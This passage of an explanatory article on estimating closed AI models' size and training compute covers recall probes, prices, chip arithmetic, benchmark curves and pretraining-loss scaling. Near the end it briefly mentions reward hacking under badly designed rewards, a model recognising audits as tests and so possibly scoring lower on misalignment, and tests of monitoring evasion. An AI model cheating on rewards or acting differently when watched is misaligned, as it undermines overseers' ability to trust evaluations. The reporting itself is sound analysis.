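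Li, chief scientist of the AI company Pine AI, assembled 1,400 questions in seven levels of difficulty. The easiest ask for facts such as the capital of Norway. The hardest ask about little-known colleges and rivers, or about the field and work of computer scientists whom few people cite. He asked them of open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters and fitted a line to their accuracy:

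accuracy = a × log₁₀(parameters) + b.

In the current version of the paper, which uses 93 open models, every tenfold increase in size adds 15.9 percentage points, and size explains 91% of the variation. To test the method, Li left out each model in turn and estimated its size from the others. The typical error was a factor of 1.48, and 86% of the estimates were within a factor of three. Newer models didn't recall noticeably more than older ones of the same size, which is an advantage over ordinary benchmarks, where small models improve every year.

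The first version, from April 2026, attracted attention for estimating that GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval of 3.2 to 28.7 trillion. In *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"* (2026), Benjamin and Lawrence reran Li's code and found two main problems.

One concerned the scoring. Models lost a point for each wrong answer, so a small model that guessed freely could score below zero on the hard levels. Li's code raised those negative scores to zero, although the paper said it didn't. This flattened the fitted line, so a given lead in accuracy corresponded to a larger difference in size, and the estimates for the best closed models went up.

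The other problem was the quality of the questions. Benjamin and Lawrence flagged 131 of the 1,400 as ambiguous or wrong, including a quarter of those about researchers, many of whom share a name with someone else in the field. After correcting both problems, they got an estimate of about 1.5 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5. They didn't offer this as the true size, and took the change as evidence that the method is too sensitive to such choices. Their checks supported three of Li's findings: recall rises steadily with size, it hasn't improved over time at a given size, and it correlates more closely with total parameters than with active ones.

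Li revised the paper after the criticism. The new version doesn't penalize wrong answers, so the adjustment to zero no longer matters, and it excludes 89 faulty questions. Its new estimate for GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion parameters.

| Analysis | Penalty for a wrong answer | Negative scores raised to zero | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, first version | 1 point | Yes | 9.7T |
| Benjamin and Lawrence | 1 point | No | 1.5T |
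| Li, revised version | None | No effect | 4.7T |
| Li, revised data with the original scoring | 1 point | Yes | 4.9T |
| Li, revised data with the harshest scoring | 2 points | No | 1.0T |

Because Li applies no penalty, nobody can tune one to get a preferred answer. The harshest scoring rule also fits the open models much less well than the other rules do, so the rows don't deserve equal weight. But changing the scoring rules alone can lower the estimate from 4.7 trillion parameters to 1.0 trillion, which is below the stated 90% interval (1.5 to 15.1 trillion). The calibration data include only two sizes at or above a trillion parameters, so the largest estimates depend on extrapolating the fitted line.

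Refusals cause a different error by making a model look smaller than it is. Accuracy rises 15.9 points for every tenfold increase in size, so a model that loses five points by declining to answer looks about half its real size. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the questions in the fifth level, compared with 15% for the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and its overall accuracy was 21.5 points lower. Without reasoning before answering, the revised estimates for Claude Opus fall from about 1.3 trillion parameters for version 4.6 to 236 billion for version 4.8. Li attributes the fall to more frequent refusals and treats such estimates as lower bounds.

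Grok 3 and Grok 4 provide a single test against a disclosed size, because they share a base model. Li first estimated 2.1 trillion parameters for Grok 3 and 3.2 trillion for Grok 4, then revised the Grok 4 estimate to 2.0 trillion. The disclosed figure is 3 trillion for both, so every estimate is within a factor of 1.5, which is encouraging. Before the disclosure, Thompson had also estimated 3 trillion for both by combining several kinds of evidence, with price playing a minor part.

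Li's revised estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is 1.6 trillion parameters, while Premoli and colleagues estimate 46 trillion. Li's figure is easier to believe because it is close to the size of the largest open models and its method has roughly reproduced a disclosed figure.

But recall, like serving speed, mainly indicates total parameters. Among the sparse open models, total parameters explain 67% of the variation in accuracy, while active parameters explain 41%. Benjamin and Lawrence think this comparison exaggerates the difference because the active counts cover a narrow range, but they agree that a sparse model with 600 billion parameters recalls about as much as a dense one of the same size. To estimate training compute, a forecaster still has to guess the share of parameters that are active and the number of training tokens.

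If GPT-5.5 has 4.7 trillion parameters, with 3–15% of them active, and was trained on 15 to 33 trillion tokens, pretraining would have taken between 1.3e25 and 1.4e26 FLOP. Using Li's full interval of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion parameters widens the range to between 4e24 and 4.5e26 FLOP, a factor of more than 100. Reinforcement learning would add to these totals.

### Comparing models by price

Comparing two models' prices is most informative about their sizes when the same company sells both on the same day. The mark-up, chips and software are then likely to be similar, so they largely cancel out. In Scher's data, size explained 90% of the variation in price among dense models on a single host, DeepInfra, even though prices for the same model varied tenfold or more across hosts.

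For closed models, API prices support size rankings such as Claude Opus 4.6 ($5) above Claude Sonnet 4.6 ($3). Li's estimates put them in the same order, at 1.6 trillion and 770 billion parameters. The ranking is more reliable than the size ratio implied by the prices, because a developer can take a larger profit on its best model than on one that competes with cheap alternatives. The ranking may not hold for training compute, because the smaller model may have trained on more text or learned from the larger one.

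Price-based estimates have to exclude premium versions. GPT-5.2 Pro costs 12 times as much per token as GPT-5.2, but Li found that its accuracy is only 0.8 percentage points higher, which corresponds to a size difference of about 12%. Customers are probably paying for more computation per answer.

When comparing models from different developers, price is more useful as an upper limit on size. If a company isn't losing money on a model, the cost of the arithmetic can't exceed the price. At $5 per million input tokens and the chip costs assumed earlier, the model therefore has at most 4.5 trillion active parameters. That limit is too high to narrow down the model's size much by itself, and cheaper chips would raise it further.

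Price can still help when combined with a method that has different weaknesses, as Li suggests. Anthropic charges $5 for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but Li estimates that their reasoning versions have 1.6 trillion and 740 billion parameters, respectively. The unchanged price doesn't prove that the size is unchanged, but it is a reason to suspect that the estimate fell because the newer model refuses more questions rather than because Anthropic halved its size.

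## Checking estimates against chips, benchmarks and pretraining loss

Estimates based on prices and recalled facts left the training compute of GPT-5.5 uncertain by a factor of more than 100. Evidence that doesn't depend on guesses about parameters and tokens can narrow such a range. Leaks occasionally reveal which chips a developer used and for how long. Benchmark scores are public for nearly every model, and since November 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic have published pretraining losses too.

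### The chips behind GPT-4

OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size or the amount of data it trained on. According to unconfirmed reports, training took about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips and lasted 90 to 100 days. An A100 has a peak speed of 312e12 FLOP/s in 16-bit formats. With 95 days and an assumed utilisation of 33%, the chip-time formula gives

25,000 × 95 × 86,400 seconds × 312e12 FLOP/s × 0.33 = 2.1e25 FLOP.

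The result depends only mildly on the two inputs that the reports leave open:

| Utilisation | 90 days | 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.8e25 | 2.0e25 |
| 40% | 2.4e25 | 2.7e25 |
| 50% | 3.0e25 | 3.4e25 |

The estimates in the table differ by less than a factor of two, but Epoch AI's guide labels its GPT-4 estimate "Speculative", which means it could be off by a factor of about 31 in either direction. This wider range accounts for possible errors in the reports. For example, 25,000 might be the size of the cluster rather than the average number of chips in use, and the 90 to 100 days might include restarts. Epoch AI's figure is also 2.1e25, but it relies on second-hand reports too, so the match isn't independent confirmation.

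A better test is whether the chip estimate fits the model's reported design. If GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion parameters with about 15% active, the active parameter count N is 270 billion. Dividing 2.1e25 by 6N gives 13 trillion training tokens, which is plausible given that Meta used 15.6 trillion for Llama 3.1 405B a year later. A result of 1 trillion or 100 trillion would have meant that at least one of the reports was badly wrong. The test is only moderately strong because the reported design is also unconfirmed and may come from the same people as the chip figures.

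The number of chips a developer could plausibly use can also limit an estimate, even when no details of the run have leaked. At 40% utilisation in BF16, an H100 performs about 3.1e21 FLOP in 90 days, so a 90-day run of 1e27 FLOP needs roughly 325,000 H100s. Premoli and colleagues estimate from prices that Claude Opus 4.6 has 46 trillion parameters. Training a dense model of that size on 25 trillion tokens would take 6.9e27 FLOP, or 2.2 million H100s for three months, which is implausible for any developer. If only 3% of the parameters were active, 67,000 H100s would be enough, so a model of that size is still plausible if it is sparse.

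### Reading compute off a benchmark curve

When a developer discloses almost nothing, Epoch AI compares the model's benchmark scores with those of models whose training compute is known, such as Llama 3 and Mistral Large. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against the logarithm of compute. It then uses the curve to estimate how much compute the comparison models would have needed to reach the closed model's score. Epoch AI checks whether the estimates stay reasonable when it leaves out some benchmark results. It may then combine the estimates with what is known about the developer's hardware.

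Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in March 2024 without giving its size, is an example. The simplified version here compares it with two other models on two benchmarks, using the scores that Meta and Anthropic reported. One of the benchmarks, GPQA, is a set of difficult science questions.

| Model | Training compute | GPQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.4e24 | 46.7% | 83.6% |
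| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8e25 | 51.1% | 87.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | Unknown | 50.4% | 86.8% |

Plotting log(score / (1 − score)) against log(compute) turns an S-shaped curve into a straight line. On GPQA, Claude 3 Opus is 84% of the way along that line from the smaller Llama to the larger one. The smaller Llama used 6.4e24 FLOP and the larger one used six times as much, so the estimate for Claude 3 Opus is 6.4e24 × 6^0.84, or 2.9e25 FLOP. MMLU also gives 2.9e25 FLOP.

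The agreement is partly luck. On this curve, a change of one percentage point on GPQA changes the estimate by a factor of 1.5, and a change of three points changes it by a factor of 3.4. A slightly different prompt can move a score that much, so Epoch AI prefers to combine many benchmarks.

More benchmarks can't correct for differences in efficiency, though. The calculation assumes that Anthropic got as much performance from each operation as Meta did. If Anthropic's methods were twice as efficient, Claude 3 Opus took only 1.4e25 FLOP. Epoch AI therefore restricts the comparison to models of similar efficiency where it can, but it has to guess whether a closed model's efficiency is similar.

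Researchers can't reuse these values to study how compute affects scores. Claude 3 Opus, plotted at 2.9e25 FLOP and 50.4%, falls exactly on the Llama curve because the 2.9e25 was calculated from that curve. Many such points in a dataset would make scores look far more predictable from compute than they are. They would also hide the differences between developers that researchers look for when studying algorithmic progress, since every imputed model would appear as efficient as the models it was compared with. Epoch AI advises excluding these entries from such analyses.

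### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

Outsiders rarely learn how accurate their estimates were, but they could check them when Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 Claude models took under 1e26 FLOP. Kaplan added that public estimates had typically been too high. According to backslashN, McCandlish confirmed that the totals include post-training and reinforcement learning as well as pretraining.

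"Most" allows for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov replied to backslashN that the larger Mythos and Fable models could all have taken more than 1e26 FLOP, and probably Opus 5.5 too. Nesov thought Opus 4.5 to 4.8 were probably below the limit.

Nesov had earlier guessed that Anthropic first trained Opus 4.x with 3e26 FLOP in FP8, which would take the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s about 88 days at 40% utilisation. After the disclosure, Nesov revised the guess to 25,000 H100s training in BF16. Half as many chips at half the speed would perform a quarter of the operations in the same time, or about 7.5e25 FLOP.

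Nesov's guesses about the model's size lead to the same totals. The table sets them beside estimates for Opus 4.6 from the price and recall methods, for which it assumes 25 trillion training tokens:

| Estimate | Active parameters | Training tokens | 6ND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premoli and colleagues' size, dense | 46T | 25T | 6.9e27 |
| Premoli and colleagues' size, 3% active | 1.4T | 25T | 2.1e26 |
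| Nesov, before the disclosure | 650B | 78T | 3.0e26 |
| Nesov, after the disclosure | 450B | 27T | 7.3e25 |
| Li's size, 15% active | 240B | 25T | 3.6e25 |
| Li's size, 3% active | 48B | 25T | 7.2e24 |

If Opus 4.6 is one of the models under the limit, the first three rows are too high by factors of at least 69, 2 and 3. Nesov adjusted the revised figure to put it below 1e26. Li's recall test predates the disclosure, and the estimates based on it needed no adjustment. This is still a weak check on them, because Kaplan gave an upper limit and added that many models were well below it.

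Overestimates aren't surprising, since a high mark-up can make a model look larger than it is in price-based methods, and benchmark curves overstate the compute of efficient developers. Kaplan's explanation is that algorithmic progress has been so fast that it now accounts for most of the growth in capability. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese press account of the article, Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without using more than 1e26 FLOP in a single run. It would still need a great deal of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

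Only Anthropic can verify the 1e26 figure, and the company had a reason to publish it, because it has been arguing that compute thresholds are a poor proxy for capability. But its statement fits the other evidence, including Li's estimates, better than the higher outside figures do.

### From pretraining loss to effective compute

Loss is the most direct evidence of how good a base model is, because the developer measures it before any post-training. To calculate it, the developer takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token in held-out text, then averages the results (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*).

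A scaling law connects loss to compute. In its simplest form,

L = E + k / C^a.

L is again the loss, and E is the minimum it can reach, which is above zero because some text is inherently unpredictable. C is the training compute, and k and a are constants. A developer finds E, k and a by training a series of models with one recipe at different scales. The developer can then use a newer model's loss to solve for C, which is that model's effective compute with the old recipe as the baseline.

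To compare two models, k isn't needed:

C₂ / C₁ = ((L₁ − E) / (L₂ − E))^(1/a).

OpenAI has published its losses but not the constants, so this calculation assumes an exponent a of 0.15, close to what Hoffmann and colleagues' equation implies for general text, and a minimum loss E of 0.5. GPT-4's loss of about 0.91 is 0.41 above that minimum, and GPT-6.2 Astra's loss, which 机器之心 gives as 0.761, is 0.261 above it. The ratio of these gaps is 1.57, and 1.57^(1/0.15) is about 20, so Astra would have about 20 times GPT-4's effective compute. Multiplying by GPT-4's 2.1e25 FLOP gives about 4e26 effective FLOP, with GPT-4's methods as the baseline. Any error in the estimate of GPT-4's compute changes this result by the same proportion.

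The choice of E matters a great deal. The table also includes an unreleased OpenAI model from November 2026 with a loss of 0.732:

| Assumed minimum loss (E) | GPT-4.5 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Unreleased model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 20 | 45 |
| 0.6 | 2.2 | 79 | 300 |

All figures are multiples of GPT-4's effective compute. In his post for OpenAI, Pachocki says nobody knows the minimum loss. He doesn't expect it to be zero, and he expects models to reach 0.68–0.70, so he must believe it is lower than that. As losses approach the minimum, each further reduction takes more effective compute, so the figures in the last column grow quickly.

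OpenAI could narrow this table's range considerably. The table holds a fixed while E varies, but a developer with its own series of training runs knows how steeply loss falls with compute, which limits the possible pairs of a and E. Suppose OpenAI knew that the slope at GPT-4's level was the one implied by a = 0.15 and E = 0.5. Varying E from 0 to 0.6 and adjusting a to keep that slope would then give Astra 14 to 27 times GPT-4's effective compute, instead of 3 to 79 times. Outsiders can't narrow the range this way because OpenAI's chart plots loss against date. Raschka would like to see the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis.

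### Tokenisers and test text

Loss is an average per token, so it depends on how the tokeniser divides text. If a new tokeniser uses fewer, longer tokens for the same text, each token contains more information and is harder to predict. The loss per token then goes up even if the model is no worse.

Zvi Mowshowitz reports in thezvi a concern that the chart may not correct for OpenAI's change of tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Without a correction, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 corresponds to about 1.1 times GPT-4's effective compute, using the same assumed constants. If the new tokeniser split OpenAI's code into 5% fewer tokens (an invented figure), GPT-4o's loss per old token would be 0.859, which corresponds to 2.4 times GPT-4's effective compute.

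Those two results can be used to test the size estimates for GPT-4o. At 3× a year, methods would have improved 3.6-fold in the 14 months between the two models. GPT-4o's physical compute would then be between 6e24 and 1.4e25 FLOP, less than GPT-4's. Erdil's estimate of 200 billion parameters, with 15 trillion training tokens, gave 2.3e24 FLOP for a sparse design and 1.8e25 for a dense one. The loss-based range falls between these two figures, which is mildly reassuring, but the range depends on the assumption that OpenAI's methods improved at the usual rate.

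Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, suggests that developers may need to report bits per byte. This measure divides the total loss over a text by the text's size in bytes, so the number of tokens no longer matters:

bits per byte = loss per token × number of tokens / (number of bytes × ln 2).

Pretraining losses measured on different test texts can't be compared directly. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's losses run from 0.313 for the original Claude in 2023 to 0.237 for Fable 5.2. All of them are far below the 0.761 of Astra, OpenAI's best model of 2026, but this doesn't show that the original Claude predicted text better than Astra, because the two companies use different text and possibly different units.

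Microsoft has published the only direct comparison between different developers' models. With OpenAI's permission, it measured its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test text, using the same tokeniser, and got 0.819. That is better than GPT-4.5's result and, according to Suleyman, similar to that of the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Even on one fixed text, a lower loss may reflect a change in training data rather than better general ability. OpenAI's test text is its own codebase, so a model that trained on more code will do better on it. Pachocki therefore warns that the measure is a poor guide to GPT-2 and GPT-3, which trained on different material. The test set is also small, and Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI scaling, says the shape of the curve could be an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

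### The steep fall in 2026

OpenAI's pretraining loss abruptly began to fall faster in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the published losses. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

With E at 0.5 and a at 0.15, the first slope corresponds to effective compute growing about 1.4× a year, and the second to about 30×. Neither rate measures algorithmic progress alone, because effective compute also grows when a developer uses more chips. If methods improved 3× a year during the slower period, OpenAI's base models must have used less physical compute over time.

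Other evidence supports that for part of the period. Epoch AI had concluded that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI was under pressure to release a strong model quickly and chose to scale up post-training on a smaller base. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes a similar shift across the industry, because training models to reason brought comparable gains for a small fraction of the cost of larger pretraining runs. The loss chart fits Epoch AI's conclusion. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.2, from December 2025, is close to GPT-4 on the chart, so its loss is higher than GPT-4.5's. If OpenAI had trained GPT-5.2's base model with as much compute as GPT-4.5 and equally good methods, its loss should have been at least as low as GPT-4.5's.

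The fast period is harder to interpret. gw (2026) argued in *gw's Shortform* that the obvious explanation is a backlog. In this view, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, applied two years of accumulated research at once and then enlarged its runs several times. Pachocki's explanation is compatible with this. He attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and a smaller part of it to AI automating the work. If they are right, extrapolating 30× a year would be a mistake, because growth would slow once the backlog ran out.

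### One model, two totals

Kaplan's figures for GPT-4o, o1, o3 and GPT-4.5 show how much estimates of effective compute based on loss can differ from those based on capability. The table calculates the loss-based estimates with the same assumed constants as before, and the capability-based estimates with the Llama family's rate of about 9 points per tenfold increase in compute.

| Model | Loss | Score on Anthropic's index | Effective compute by loss | Effective compute by score |
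|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 1 | 1 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 1 | 53 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 1.03 | 280 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 1.6 | 13 |

The last two columns are multiples of GPT-4o's effective compute. GPT-4.5 has about 1.6 times as much as o3 when measured by loss, but o3 has over 20 times as much as GPT-4.5 when measured by score. The numbers are rough because the exchange rate comes from two Llama models on Epoch AI's public index, but the two columns would rank the models differently under any plausible constants.

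Epoch AI's public index scores o1 at 142.7 and o3 at 147.1, close to Anthropic's figures, so Anthropic's choice of index isn't responsible for the disagreement. Anthropic's own models show the same disagreement. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of 0.279, according to 机器之心, but score 130, 132.9 and 140.5. At the Llama exchange rate, 3.7 Sonnet has 15 times the effective compute of 3.5 Sonnet by score, but the same amount by loss.

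Both totals can be correct because they measure different things. The loss-based total is the compute that the old pretraining recipe would have needed to predict text as well as the new model does. The benchmark-based total is the compute that the old recipe, including its post-training, would have needed to match the new model's benchmark scores. No developer has tested whether 280 times GPT-4o's compute would have produced a model as good as o3 without o3's reinforcement learning.

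The gap also means that the benchmark method doesn't work for estimating a reasoning model's physical compute from the scores of non-reasoning models. Extending the Llama line to o3's score of 147 on Epoch AI's index gives 5e27 FLOP, ten times Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4. But o3's loss is almost the same as GPT-4o's, which suggests that they have similar base models, and Epoch AI has guessed that reinforcement learning added at most 30% to the base model's compute. Anyone estimating compute from benchmarks should therefore compare reasoning models only with other reasoning models.

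Loss and score agree better when post-training changes less. Across three unreleased Anthropic models from August, September and November 2026, loss fell from 0.238 to 0.231 to 0.225 while the score rose from 175.8 to 181.8 to 186.3. But the August model scores lower than Opus 5.5 (177.4), even though Opus 5.5 has a higher loss (0.243).

### Which measure the companies want to track

OpenAI and Anthropic published their losses as part of an argument about how to slow AI development if it becomes dangerous. Pachocki, writing for OpenAI, wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross a limit until they reach a specific milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI systems. He argues that benchmarks become obsolete as models master them, whereas perplexity has tracked general ability since GPT-2. New abilities also tend to appear as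 loss falls, before anyone thinks to test for them. For example, OpenAI's models began solving open problems in mathematics once the company upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76.

Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. His first objection to using it as a limit is that loss diverges from capability. A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, although o3 was the stronger model.

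His second objection is that developers could make their losses look worse with almost no downside. According to 机器之心, they could change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, or add other training objectives, without weakening the finished model. Customers don't pay for low loss, so nobody would complain. By contrast, to lower a model's score on a capability index, a developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results. A deliberately raised loss would also make the model's effective compute look too small.

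Kaplan also worries that a cap on pretraining would push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. He offers preliminary evidence that larger base models are safer. In Anthropic's automated audits, the score for misaligned behaviour was 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest of four recent models, and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest. But Fable 5.2 was the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, which could have lowered its score.

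Anthropic would keep loss as an early warning and add an index of finished models' capabilities, direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research, as IT之家 also reports. The two positions are closer than the dispute suggests, since Pachocki's proposal already allows for "other measurements" and he lists failure to capture reasoning as a weakness of perplexity. Both companies have also committed to giving independent evaluators access similar to that of employees. They could then directly compare a model's loss, benchmark scores and operation count, which no outsider can do for a closed model today.
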